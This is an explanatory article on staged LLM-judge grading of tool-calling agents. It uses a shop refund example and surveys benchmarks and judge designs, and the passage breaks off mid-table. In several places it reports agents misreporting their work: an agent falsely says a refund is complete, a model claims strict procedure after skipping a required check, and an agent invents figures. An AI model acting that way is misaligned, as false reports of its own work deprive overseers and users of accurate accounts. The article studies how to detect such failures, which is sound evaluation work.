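# How staged LLM judges grade tool-calling agents for correctness and coverage

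## Tool-calling runs and the two kinds of error in them

Staged LLM grading is a method for evaluating AI agents that act through software tools. A large language model (LLM) reads a record of what the agent did and a description of the tools it had, and looks for mistakes. The grading has separate stages because an agent can do something wrong or leave something out, and looking for one kind of error tends to miss the other.

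### Agents, tools and traces

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act as well as write. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle. A user makes a request in plain language, and the program passes it to the model. If the model needs a tool, it writes a call, a short structured object with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The program runs the tool and gives the model the result, called the return. The model then makes another call or writes its final answer. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the final answer. A trace is the written record of a run, including every message, call and return.

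A tool schema declares a tool's name, purpose, and parameters, including each parameter's type and whether it is required. The schema below, for a shop's refund tool, follows the format in *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software.

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund one item of an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
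    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "item_id":  { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item_id"]
  }
}
```

An argument is the value an agent supplies for a parameter in a particular call. A call to this tool breaks the schema if it omits `item_id` or has a list where the string should be.

Tools also have dependencies, where one call must come before another because the later call needs the earlier one's output or permission. In the Model Context Protocol specification's shopping basket example, `create_basket` returns an identifier that `add_item` needs as an argument. A refund, by contrast, might need approval from a policy check without using any value from it. The protocol's tool definition has fields for a name, a title, a description, icons, input and output schemas and some annotations, but none for dependencies between tools. Whoever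 builds an evaluation has to record them elsewhere or leave the judge to infer them.

A tool-calling run is usually represented as a graph, with a node for each call and an arrow from each call to the ones that must wait for it. The arrows cannot form a cycle, because if A had to finish before B and B before A, neither could start. The graph is therefore called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for graders, uses six DAG shapes, including a straight line and a diamond whose parallel branches meet again.

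An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's work. In Verma and colleagues' set-up, the judge receives the user's request, the schemas of all the available tools and the agent's sequence of calls. One version of their prompt also includes a reference, or correct answer, which in this case is the expected sequence of calls. The other version omits it, so the judge has to determine what the agent should have done. Judging without a reference is more common once an agent is in use, because nobody has written down the right calls for new requests.

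### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent for a refund on the damaged lamp in order 5512 and an email confirming it. The agent has four tools. `get_order` returns the items in an order and their item numbers. `check_refund_policy` takes an item number and returns whether the shop's rules allow a refund. `issue_refund` pays the money back, and the agent may use it only after the policy check has approved the item. `send_email` sends the confirmation, which has to wait until there is a refund to confirm. The graph is a straight line:

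`get_order → check_refund_policy → issue_refund → send_email`

Order 5512 contains a lamp, item 5512-1, and a lampshade, item 5512-2. The agent calls `get_order` and receives both item numbers. It then calls `issue_refund` for item 5512-2, and the shop's system accepts the call. The agent tells the customer that everything is done, and the run ends.

| Tool | What the task needed | What the trace contains |
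|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | order 5512 | order 5512 |
| `check_refund_policy` | item 5512-1 | no call |
| `issue_refund` | item 5512-1, after approval | item 5512-2, without approval |
| `send_email` | a confirmation to the customer | no call |

The agent issued the refund with a wrong argument, the lampshade's number instead of the lamp's, and without the required policy check. The customer also never got the email. The agent's closing message is false too, but that is an error in the answer, not in the calls. Some evaluations also grade answers. *ToolFailBench* (2026), for example, has separate labels for agents that ignore what a tool returned and for agents that add invented data to it.

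### Correctness errors and coverage gaps

An agent makes a correctness error when it calls the wrong tool, passes a wrong argument, or makes a call before its prerequisites are met. A coverage gap is something the task required that the agent never did. The lampshade's item number is a correctness error, and the missing email is a coverage gap.

A grader can find the wrong item number by checking whether each call in the trace was correct. This won't reveal the missing email, because the trace has no entry for a call that never happened. To notice the omission, the grader has to list the customer's requests and look for each one in the trace.

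The distinction is close to the one between precision and recall, which Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* applies to tool calls. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's calls that the agent made. An agent can have perfect precision after making only one of several needed calls, or perfect recall after making all of them along with a dozen pointless ones.

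The comparison with precision and recall breaks down when an agent calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. In Google Cloud's sample data, an agent that should switch off device_2 switches off device_3. If a match requires the same tool and arguments, this mistake lowers both precision, because the agent's call is not in the reference, and recall, because the expected call is not in the trace. The same problem arises when the agent refunds the lampshade instead of the lamp, since strictly speaking the lamp was never refunded. Verma and colleagues avoid this by computing coverage from tool names alone, as the share of expected tools that the agent called at all. By this measure, the agent covered `issue_refund`, so refunding the wrong item is only a correctness error. This convention is slightly generous to the agent, but it avoids counting one mistake twice.

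Keeping the two kinds of error apart matters because agents differ in which they are prone to. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) sorts mistakes in tool choice into invented, missing and superfluous tools. Missing tools made up 85.64% of such mistakes by Gemini-2.0-Pro, which invented none. For GPT-4o, 49.72% were missing tools and 47.16% were invented ones. Both models are old by now, but a single error rate would have hidden that Gemini-2.0-Pro needed to call more tools, while GPT-4o also needed to stop inventing them.

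### The skipped policy check

The skipped policy check fits both definitions. It is a correctness error because the agent made the refund call without first completing a prerequisite, and a coverage gap because the task required the check. The same run has either two correctness errors and one gap, or one correctness error and two gaps, depending on how the skipped check is classified.

Published graders classify such a slip differently. The judge prompt in *HINTBench* (2026), which sorts runs into safe and unsafe, lists skipped mandatory checks alongside steps in the wrong order as breaches of procedure, so it treats the omission as a fault in what the agent did. *Agent Seer* (2026) has its judge score the completeness of the chosen tools under tool selection and the handling of dependencies under ordering, so a skipped check could fall under either or both. *Cutscene Agent* (2026), which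 evaluates agents that build animated 3D scenes, has a similar overlap. One of its formulas measures the share of essential operations performed and another the share of dependencies respected, so skipping an essential prerequisite would lower both.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, ran into this problem of double counting with their own tool, AgentPex. It uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions, sorts them into groups, and has a judge check the trace against each group. The groups overlap, so a rule such as "do not write to the user and call a tool in the same message" can appear in both the workflow and output groups, and an agent that breaks it once is penalized twice. They warn that this makes the failure look worse than it was.

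So a grading prompt has to specify which stage counts a skipped prerequisite. One workable rule depends on whether the agent made the dependent call. If it did, as in the lampshade example, it acted without permission, and the skipped prerequisite is a correctness error. If the agent had stopped after `get_order`, no call would have been out of order, and the missing policy check would be a coverage error.

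### ToolScan's seven error types

Lists of tool-calling errors can be lopsided. An early example, *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), defined seven types and tested models for them on 150 queries. The right-hand column below applies each type to the refund.

| ToolScan's type | Definition | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient API calls | too few calls to fulfil the request | no call to `send_email` |
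| Incorrect argument value | a wrong value, or a required argument left out | the lampshade's number for the lamp's |
| Incorrect argument name | an invented parameter | `product` for `item_id` |
| Incorrect argument type | a value of the wrong type | the number 5512 for the string "5512" |
| Repeated API calls | exactly the same call again | two identical refunds |
| Incorrect function name | a tool that is not on the list | `refund_order` |
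| Invalid format | a call in an unsuitable format | a call with a bracket missing |

Of the seven error types, only insufficient calls is a coverage gap. The other six concern calls the agent made. They include leaving out a required argument, because a grader can see that omission by reading the call. None of the seven covers the order of calls, so a refund issued before its policy check would show up, if at all, as an insufficient call.

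Only one of the seven error types concerns coverage, and it was the most common. On a scale where 1 means no such errors, GPT-4 (the January 2024 preview) scored 0.84 on coverage and at least 0.93 on each of the other types. GPT-4o scored 0.59 on coverage and at least 0.88 on the others. In one case, a user asked for details of the film *Endgame* and for the services streaming it in the United States. GPT-4 looked up the film but never called the tool for streaming services. Kokane and colleagues say such failures happen partly because models stop after answering the first part of a request, and also because they confuse similar tools. Some coverage errors therefore began as a wrong choice of tool.

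The models have long been superseded, but the list is still used. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, sets out the seven types and merges them with later schemes. One of those schemes, by Bandlamudi and colleagues, has categories for wrong tools, bad inputs, unreadable outputs and failing servers, but none for a call the agent never made.

### Why a judge reads the trace

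The agent's final answer reports that everything is done, but that report may be wrong, so reading it is the simplest way to grade the refund but not a reliable one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, each under a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and found that the agents' own reports were the least reliable part of the trace. In one task, the handbook forbade sending an insurer any request based on lab results more than six months old. The results on file were a day too old, but Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

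Checking the database would expose the lampshade refund, but not an agent that refunded the right lamp and sent the email without running the policy check, because the end state would be correct. Sharma and colleagues examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them. One rather minor breach, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, accounts for 449 of the 723 breaches they counted across all of that model's runs, which makes the figure less alarming, but they also counted 30 skipped verifications.

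Comparing the trace with one expected sequence of calls checks the procedure but is too strict. The exact-match score in Google Cloud's documentation is 1 if the two sequences are identical and 0 otherwise, so an agent that does everything right but looks up the order twice gets the same 0 as one that does nothing. Anthropic found such tests brittle because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers hadn't thought of. Looser matching can be too lenient. Google Cloud's any-order match ignores sequence, so it would pass an agent that refunded the lamp before checking the policy.

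Much of the grading needs no language model. A deterministic check is a test in ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same trace. Such checks can catch an unknown tool, a missing argument or a wrong type, and they can catch the skipped policy check if someone has declared the dependency. The lampshade error is harder to catch because the item number is a string, as the schema requires, and belongs to order 5512. It is wrong only because the customer's request said "lamp". Verma and colleagues' deterministic scorer would miss this error even with a reference, because it compares argument names but not their values.

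Code can catch more errors if people write more tests. Panavas and colleagues used no LLM judge and instead wrote 824 tests for their 65 tasks, 592 for things that had to be true at the end of a run and 232 for things that had to be false. A judge is useful where nobody has written such tests. It can connect "the damaged lamp" with item 5512-1, and it can tell from the request that an email was due. Most of the errors that remain seem to be errors of meaning, such as picking the wrong item or leaving out the email. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), which tested Grok-4 and Gemini-2.0-Thinking among others, found that wrongly chosen tools and redundant calls were the most common errors, while wrong types and invented parameters were rarer.

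However, an LLM judge can be wrong, and can give different verdicts on the same trace. Anthropic advises using deterministic graders where possible and LLM graders where necessary. For the refund, code would check the types, the required arguments and the order of the calls, and the judge would decide which item the customer meant.

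## How the evaluation is divided into stages

A staged evaluation runs the deterministic checks first and then asks the judge one question at a time. The order described here suits the refund task and most tasks like it. Published systems use different orders, mostly because their grades serve different purposes.

### The procedure in order

The evaluator starts by collecting the customer's request, the rules the agent works under, the tool schemas, the dependencies and the trace. Traces come in many formats, so AgentPex, the tool by Sharma and colleagues, first converts each one into the same layout, with the agent's instructions, the schemas and the messages in order. Numbering the steps also helps, because later findings have to refer to them.

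Code then runs the deterministic checks and passes the results to the judge along with the trace. A failed check shouldn't end the evaluation, because an agent that misspelt a parameter may also have failed to send the email.

Next, the judge decides whether each call used the right tool and arguments. It should consider only the information available to the agent at that step. If a lookup returned a wrong item number and the agent used it because it had no reason to doubt it, the judge should attribute the error to the tool, even if a later result shows that the number was wrong.

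The evaluation covers the calls first, then the dependencies between them. Code can confirm that a policy check came before a refund, but a judge has to read what the check returned, because the refund isn't authorized if the check refused it or approved a different item.

The judge then turns to what is missing, and for this it starts from the request instead of the trace.

Finally, the evaluator merges the findings and gives a verdict, citing the steps that support it. The evaluator shouldn't look for new faults at this stage, because no later stage would check them.

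### A skeleton prompt

The skeleton below shows what each stage receives and must return. Each stage would be a separate call to the judge model.

```text
PREPARED BY CODE
  request        the user's messages
  rules          the agent's instructions and policies
  schemas        declarations of all available tools
  dependencies   earlier tool, later tool, reason
  trace          messages, calls and returns, with numbered steps
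  code_findings  faults found by deterministic checks

STAGE A: CALLS
  Receives:  request, rules, schemas, trace, code_findings
  Task:      Take each call in turn. Use only the request, the rules
             and what tools had returned before that step. Decide
             whether the tool and each argument were right.
             Do not report missing calls.
  Returns:   for each call: step, verdict (right / wrong / unclear),
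             faulty argument, evidence steps, reason

STAGE B: DEPENDENCIES
  Receives:  rules, dependencies, trace, code_findings
  Task:      For each call with a prerequisite, find the earlier step
             that met it. Check that this step succeeded and that it
             concerned the same item.
  Returns:   for each prerequisite: step, verdict (met / not met /
             unclear), evidence steps, reason

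STAGE C: OMISSIONS
  Receives:  request, rules, schemas, trace, findings of stage B
  Task:      List every action the request and rules required, and
             quote the words that require it. Look for each action in
             the trace. Skip prerequisites that stage B reported.
  Returns:   for each requirement: quoted words, status (done / partly
             done / omitted / did not apply), evidence steps, reason

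STAGE D: VERDICT
  Receives:  trace, code_findings, findings of stages A to C
  Task:      Merge findings that have the same cause. Reject findings
             that their evidence does not support. Add none.
  Returns:   pass or fail, correctness errors, coverage gaps,
             rejected findings
```

On the refund run, stage A should report the lampshade's item number as an error, citing the customer's word "lamp" and the listing that `get_order` returned. If someone had declared the dependency, the judge would receive the missing approval as a code finding. Otherwise, stage B should report it. Stage C should report the missing email. It may also report that the agent never refunded the lamp, but this is the same error that stage A reported, so stage D merges the two. The verdict is a fail, with two correctness errors and one coverage gap.

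Two rules help keep the judge from inventing findings. It can answer "unclear" when the trace doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between right and wrong. In stage C, it must also quote the words each requirement is based on, which makes it harder to fault an agent for skipping something nobody asked for.

### Fixing the requirements before judging

Stage C has a weakness because the judge can see the trace while writing the list of requirements. If the agent stopped after the refund and reported that everything was done, the judge may write a list that also stops at the refund.

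In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used two passes to grade 1,451 runs by 15 models on customer-service tasks for a simulated bank. In the first pass, a model writes a "task contract" containing the user's goal, the constraints, the required actions and the acceptable ways for the run to end. They instruct this model not to score the agent. The contract is then frozen, and in the second pass, an LLM judge grades the run against it without being told which model the agent used or what official score the run received.

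For each item in the contract, the second pass returns one of five statuses: satisfied, partial, failed, omitted or not exposed. It also lists the turns that support the status and gives a short reason. "Failed" and "omitted" correspond roughly to correctness errors and coverage gaps, so the judge has to distinguish the two. Ordinary code converts the statuses into scores, so the judge never gives a number.

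Fixing the list early can lead to wrong grades, because some requirements depend on what happens during the run. If the policy check rules out a refund for the lamp, the agent should not pay one, and an email confirming it would be false. A contract that simply lists "refund the lamp" and "send a confirmation" would then fail a correct run. Guo and colleagues' contracts can hold more than one valid ending, which helps, but the first pass has to list those endings in advance.

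It is still unclear how accurate the second pass is. The pipeline accepted 1,439 of its own gradings automatically, an AI assistant settled the other 12, and Guo and colleagues had no independent human double annotation. Some indirect support comes from a statistical model fitted to the grades. It predicted the average official scores of models from families it had not seen with a mean error of 4.83 points out of 100, compared with 8.46 for guessing the average of the other models. So the grades carry information about how well an agent does, at least when averaged over about a hundred runs. But the grades and the official scores come from the same runs, and predicting averages well is weak evidence that a particular finding is right.

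### Drawing the requirements from instructions and schemas

AgentPex also writes down its requirements before judging, but separates them by kind. One model call extracts rules about what the agent may write to the user, another extracts rules about the order of steps, and a third looks for pairs of tool calls that the instructions forbid. The prompts instruct each call to extract only what the text states explicitly and to return an empty list if it finds nothing. Rules about arguments come directly from the schemas. For each task, one more call predicts a plan, meaning the sequence of tool calls the request should need, and another predicts the system's final state.

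Separate judges then use these lists. One compares the arguments of every call with the schema, and another checks whether the values came from the conversation or were made up. A third checks the trace for each step of the predicted plan. No judge therefore has to assess both argument validity and plan sufficiency in the same prompt. If the agent skipped a lookup but got the same information from a different call, the plan judge still counts the step as done.

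The division between code and judge is less consistent. Code checks for forbidden pairs by comparing each call with the next, which is fast and certain, although it would miss a forbidden pair with a harmless call in between. AgentPex uses a language model to check types and required parameters, which code could do just as well. Sharma and colleagues recommend that future systems use code to check such rules.

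The predicted plan requires the most caution. In one airline task, a customer with seven reservations suspected that some were mistakes. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked them up, pointed out the clashes, cancelled the two that the customer chose and reported success. The benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex's plan also included fetching the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, and the plan judge flagged that step as missing.

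Skipping the check is risky because, as Sharma and colleagues argue, a cancellation can fail silently. A careful agent would check, but a language model wrote the plan and the agent never saw it. Unless the airline's instructions require a second look, the omission is a departure from one model's idea of good practice. The order to extract only explicit rules can't prevent this, since a plan is a prediction by design. A grader that counts omissions should distinguish steps that the rules require from steps that would merely have been sensible.

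### Stopping at the first failure

In the skeleton, every stage runs on every trace. Some evaluations instead stop at the first fault, so that each failed run gets a single explanation.

*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), an IBM benchmark with over 8,000 tools, uses a staged evaluation called a waterfall. The evaluator first reruns the agent's tool calls and compares the information they return with what the reference calls return. Code does the comparison where it can, and an LLM judge decides unclear cases, such as when the same fact appears in a different format. Only runs that pass go on to the next stage, where the judge checks whether the agent's final answer is correct and supported by what the tools returned. For tasks that restrict which sources the agent may use, code separately checks whether it used a forbidden one, whether or not the answer was right.

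Comparing what the calls return lets any set of calls pass if it recovers the needed facts, even if the agent took an unexpected route. Extra calls aren't penalized, so the first stage tests coverage more than precision. The method requires calls that are safe to repeat, as they are in VAKRA, whose tools query local databases. Grading the shop's agent this way would issue its refunds a second time, unless the shop had a test copy of its system.

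A waterfall shows where runs drop out. In a related analysis, Naik and colleagues counted how many runs had the right tools, then how many of those also had the right argument names, the right values and finally a correct answer. On tasks where GPT-5.5 had to combine a few general-purpose tools, 86.6% of runs had the right tools and 83.3% also had the right argument names. Only 64.1% had the right values as well, and 50.0% also reached a correct answer. More runs dropped out because of wrong values than because of wrong tools, which the final 50.0% alone would not have shown.

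Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, use an ordered list of rules to explain failures. Their benchmark puts agents in front of vague, contradictory or rude simulated users, and code decides whether a run succeeded by checking the required actions, their order and the final state. A language model then gives each failed run one of five labels. It goes through the rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match:

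1. The agent used a forbidden tool.
2. It changed nothing, although the task required changes (premature termination).
3. It made some of the required kinds of change but not all (partial completion).
4. It made calls in the wrong order, or skipped a required lookup.
5. It wrote the wrong values.

Under these rules, the refund run would count as partial completion, assuming that sending an email counts as a change. The third rule matches because the agent never called `send_email`, and the classifier stops there. It would therefore not record the skipped policy check or the lampshade refund, although refunding the wrong item was arguably the agent's worst mistake.

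The order of the labels affects how to read the results. Yang and colleagues labelled every failed run of four models and found that a wrong sequence of calls was the most common failure, even though that label is available only to runs that used no forbidden tool and made every required kind of change. Wrong sequences must therefore be at least as common as their count, though the count may include a few runs without this fault, since the prompt notes that some tools whose names suggest lookups are registered as making changes. Wrong values come last in the list, so their count leaves out every run that also had an earlier fault, and a low count doesn't mean that agents rarely write wrong values.

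This step may not need a language model. All five labels depend only on facts that code has already computed, such as whether a certain failure is on the list and how many changes the agent made. Code could apply the rules without error and leave the model to write the explanation.

So stopping early suits a benchmark meant to sort failures into non-overlapping groups, but not someone repairing an agent, who would have to fix the missing email and rerun the test before finding out about the lampshade.

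### One judge or several

All these designs assume that a judge does better with a narrow question than with the whole evaluation. The main evidence for this comes from traces in which people marked the errors by hand.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 such traces with 841 marked errors. Of these, 117 come from a team of agents that answers research questions from the GAIA benchmark, and 31 from a single agent that repairs software for the SWE-bench benchmark. For each error, the annotators recorded its place in the trace, its type, the evidence for it and how much it mattered. The types cover much more than tool calls, including faulty reasoning and bad planning.

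Patronus AI's *TRAIL* also includes a baseline in which a single judge receives the entire trace and must find the errors, locate them and name their types in one pass. Judges did badly at this. In May 2025, the top model on the leaderboard for the GAIA traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% for getting both the location and the type right.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the evaluation among separate judges for logic, efficiency, plan quality, plan adherence, tool choice and tool use. On half of the GAIA traces, which contained 281 marked errors, these judges, running on Claude Sonnet 4, together found 267 (95%). TRAIL's single judge found 154 at best. The separate judges also correctly located 241 errors, compared with 138 for the single judge.

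Using separate judges helped most with low-impact errors. They found 81% of the 57 such errors, while the single judge found no more than 30%. This would be expected if a judge with many things to check reports the obvious problems and then stops checking.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Jia and colleagues ruled out one alternative by giving the single judge a description of the agents' architecture, which the separate judges also had. It found only three more errors. But the separate judges' prompts also contained one or two worked examples from the other half of the traces, and Jia and colleagues mention none in describing the improved single judge. Tailoring a prompt in this way can matter a lot. In a later test, the logic judge caught 57.9% of the errors in its area with a generic prompt and 83.6% with the added description, examples and output template.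 A fair test of dividing the work would give one judge all the examples and measure how far it still fell behind the separate judges.

The 95% also depends on who decides whether a judge has "found" an error. For that figure, people compared the judges' comments with the marked errors. For the later tests, Jia and colleagues gave this task to another language model, which was stricter. With identical prompts, the tool-use judge's success rate was 96.9% when people did the comparison and 78.6% when the model did.

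### Judging step by step

A second comparison holds the judge model fixed. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) divided the work by location in the trace instead of by topic. Their system judges each step in its own short prompt, then adds a few judgments about the whole run. They ran GPT-5.4 both inside this system and as a single judge of the full trace. They work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, so they have an interest in the result.

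In the table, "place" is the share of flagged steps that annotators also marked, and "both" is the share of flagged errors with the right place and type. "Type" is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for naming the kinds of error.

| Judge | GAIA: place | GAIA: type | GAIA: both | SWE-bench: place | SWE-bench: type | SWE-bench: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single judge | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.183 | 0.238 | 0.148 | 0.050 |
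| GPT-5.4, single judge | 0.292 | 0.434 | 0.146 | 0.070 | 0.504 | 0.014 |
| AgentCompass, several stages | 0.657 | 0.309 | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 0.823 | 0.547 | 0.616 | 0.860 | 0.698 | 0.638 |

The same model was nearly three times as accurate at locating errors on GAIA when it judged step by step, and twelve times as accurate on the longer SWE-bench traces. It improved much less at naming error types. A model that reads a whole trace seems able to tell roughly what went wrong but not where. Length is part of the problem, since 22.6% of the SWE-bench traces were too long for GPT-5.4 to read in one piece. The single judge's scores exclude those traces.

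Madvil and colleagues write that earlier multi-stage pipelines locate errors better than single judges but struggle to name their types. One such pipeline is AgentCompass, which passes a trace through several stages and remembers errors from earlier traces. On GAIA, it located errors better than both single judges in the table but was worse than both at naming their types. On SWE-bench, it located errors only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. These published scores cover one pipeline and don't control for the underlying model, so they are weak evidence about multi-stage grading in general. A plausible reading is that staging helps more when each stage gets a smaller piece of the trace than when every stage has to process all of it.

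Judges' difficulty naming error types is also partly due to TRAIL's labels. Annotators labelled the same step both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" for the same behaviour, skipping a search that the plan called for. The labelled error locations are inconsistent too. When an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments, annotators sometimes marked the step where the model wrote the call and sometimes the step where the tool rejected it. A judge can therefore lose points on an error's type or location even if it understood the error.

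An evaluation that judges single steps still needs a stage that judges the whole run. In an example from Madvil and colleagues, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and ended up inventing them. Both the step-by-step and the whole-run judgments caught the invention, but only the step-by-step judgments caught the malformed calls. Only the whole-run judgments caught that the agent had never retrieved relevant evidence and had wasted effort repeating failed calls. Similarly, correctness errors tend to show up in single steps, and coverage gaps in the whole run.

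### False alarms

A judge that flags every step will find every error, so finding 267 errors instead of 154 is an improvement only if the extra flags are mostly right. Using six judges increases the chance of incorrect flags because each judge can add its own.

Jia and colleagues report a precision for each judge on the test traces, from 0.37 for plan quality to 0.88 for tool use. They attribute the low figures partly to gaps in TRAIL's labels, because their judges sometimes flagged real errors that the annotators had missed. That may well have happened, but the published numbers seem to measure how well each judge picked out the errors assigned to it from all those the annotators had marked. For all six judges, the precision, recall and accuracy fit a count over exactly 281 items, the number of marked errors. The plan-quality judge, for example, would have caught 10 of the 14 errors assigned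 to it, caught 17 that belonged to other judges, and correctly passed over the remaining 250.

If that reading is right, a "false positive" is a real error that the wrong judge reported, and a complaint about a correct step would not be counted. The comparison with the single judge also leaves out such complaints, because it covers only how many marked errors each approach found. The study gives good evidence that separate judges miss fewer errors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would have to read through.

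Madvil and colleagues' measures have nearly the opposite gap. Their score for place falls each time a system flags a step that the annotators left unmarked, so it penalizes false alarms, but it ignores missed errors. A judge that correctly flagged one obvious mistake and missed ten others would get a perfect score. By this measure, about 18% of the step-by-step system's flags on GAIA were in the wrong place, compared with 71% for the single judge. Only the score for error types counts both misses and false alarms, and on that score the step-by-step system's advantage on GAIA shrinks to 0.547 against 0.434.

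The two studies partly support each other, since one suggests that dividing the work reduces misses and the other that it reduces false alarms. However, they tested different systems, and neither shows that dividing the work reduces both in a single system.

Human reviewers checked 13 violations flagged by AgentPex's output-rule judge, GPT-5 mini (August 2025 version), and found no false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 13 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five. The reviewers looked at only two runs that the judge had passed, so the check provides almost no evidence about how often the judge misses violations.

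### Cost and inherited mistakes

Separate stages require more model calls. AgentPex made about nine calls per trace, which used some 78,000 tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) and took 139 seconds. With GPT-5 mini, this cost about 1.9 cents per trace, or $19 for a thousand. Extracting the general rules took another five calls, but only once for each set of agent instructions. A top model would cost much more, and the cost grows with the length of the trace if every step is judged separately. At these rates, cost is probably not the main objection for most teams. The delay of about two minutes per trace would matter more to someone who wants to stop a bad refund before it goes out.

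Sharma and colleagues suggest using a strong model to extract the rules and a cheaper one to check them, because they consider turning long instructions into precise rules the harder task. They did not test this and used GPT-5 mini for both.

More seriously, a mistake in an early stage can spread to later ones. In AgentPex, the model that predicts the final state must treat the predicted plan as authoritative, and its prompt instructs it not to reinterpret the agent's policies. Suppose the plan for the lamp included a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The predicted final state would also include the refund, and an agent that rightly refused it would fail both checks. The two failures would seem to confirm each other independently, although both came from the same mistake. A frozen task contract carries the same risk, since the second pass has to judge the run against whatever the first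 pass wrote. In a waterfall, a wrong verdict at the first stage prevents the later stages from evaluating the run.

A single mistake by the agent can similarly be counted more than once. If the agent invents an order number, it may fail the argument check, depart from the plan and miss the expected final state, so one fault appears as three. The skeleton's last stage therefore merges findings with a common cause, although the judge can also make mistakes when merging them.

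The extracted rules are the best place for human review. Sharma and colleagues checked ten by hand and found nine faithful to the agent's instructions, but the tenth omitted the condition that limited when it applied. A rule like that would cause the same false alarm in run after run. For the airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps, few enough for someone to read through once before thousands of grades depend on them.

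## Checking each call against its declared parameters

The lampshade refund makes a good test case for checking arguments, because only one of its values is wrong.

Suppose the shop has since given `issue_refund` an optional third parameter, for how to pay the money back:

```json
"method": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["original_payment", "store_credit"],
  "default": "original_payment"
}
```

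The agent's call now looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "5512",
    "item_id": "5512-2",
    "method": "original_payment"
  }
}
```

### What code can check

A validator, meaning code that compares calls with schemas, first checks the tool's name. If the shop had declared no tool called `issue_refund`, the check would stop there because there would be no schema to compare the call with. The validator then looks for the two required parameters, for parameters that the schema doesn't declare, and for values of the wrong type. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for improving agents' tool calls, uses a validator of this kind and keeps only the calls that pass every check. Code can also check values against a schema's list of allowed values, such as the one for `method`, or against a required format, such as a date pattern. The lampshade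 call passes all these checks.

An LLM judge could run the same checks, but less reliably. *ToolLoop* (2026), a method for generating training data, used Qwen-Max to verify tool calls, and its verdicts agreed with human annotations 94% of the time. The disagreements mainly concerned limits on single parameters. For instance, the model sometimes accepted a fractional number where the schema required an integer.

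*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) makes a more general case, using diagrams that show which statements support which. A validator catches every missing required field by design, but an LLM reviewer catches only some of them, so even a very good reviewer's pass doesn't guarantee that every required field is present.

Code can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well models write checkers for agents, describes one that Qwen3.7 Plus wrote for a DNA-analysis task. The tool's `mutation_type` parameter is optional and defaults to an insertion, so an agent that needs an insertion can leave it out. The checker treated the missing parameter as empty text, compared that with the expected value and failed a correct call. The model had also written tests for its checker, but none of them left the parameter out. A hand-written validator can contain the same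 mistake, so it's worth testing with at least one call that relies on each default.

### Valid calls with wrong values

A call can fit its schema and still be wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn restaurant orders into structured data. The best, GPT-OSS 120B-fast, always produced output that fit the schema, but the content was right only 83.0% of the time. When the software forced Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, to follow the schema, all of its output was valid but only 2.0% was right. In one case, a customer wanted something vegan and, in the same sentence, a classic burger with extra cheese. The right response was to ask for clarification, but Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted the burger.

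Valid but wrong values also do more damage than they appear to. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that a single wrong but schema-valid argument raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points, and by 44.7 points when the call ran without an error. The increase was presumably larger for those calls because no error message alerted the agent to the mistake. LLM judges detected only a fraction of this effect.

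Some wrong values are implausible whatever the user asked for. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator that gives agents feedback on their calls, checks for these with a separate LLM prompt after other checks have covered types. The prompt covers formats described only in words, common-sense ranges, such as an interest rate between 0 and 1, and arguments that repeat each other, such as a "large pizza" whose size is also "large". The LLM must accept a value if it is unsure. Its main inputs are the call and the schema, without the user's request, so it could reject a refund for item "banana" but not one that gives the lampshade's item number when the user meant the lamp.

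A judge can find that error only by comparing the call with the request or with a known right answer. *PluginEval* (2026) uses the second method, which is easier, and gives its judge the correct calls. The judge first matches tools by exact name, then sets aside pairs in which either call has no arguments, and then decides whether the remaining arguments mean the same as the correct ones. This order prevents a wrong tool from also being counted as wrong arguments. The name matching doesn't need a language model, though, and someone has to write the correct calls in advance.

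### Agent Seer's six argument scores

*Agent Seer* rates a call's arguments on six criteria, each scored from 0 to 10. An LLM judge assigns all six scores, although code could compute most of them.

| Score | Question | Can code answer it? |
|---|---|---|
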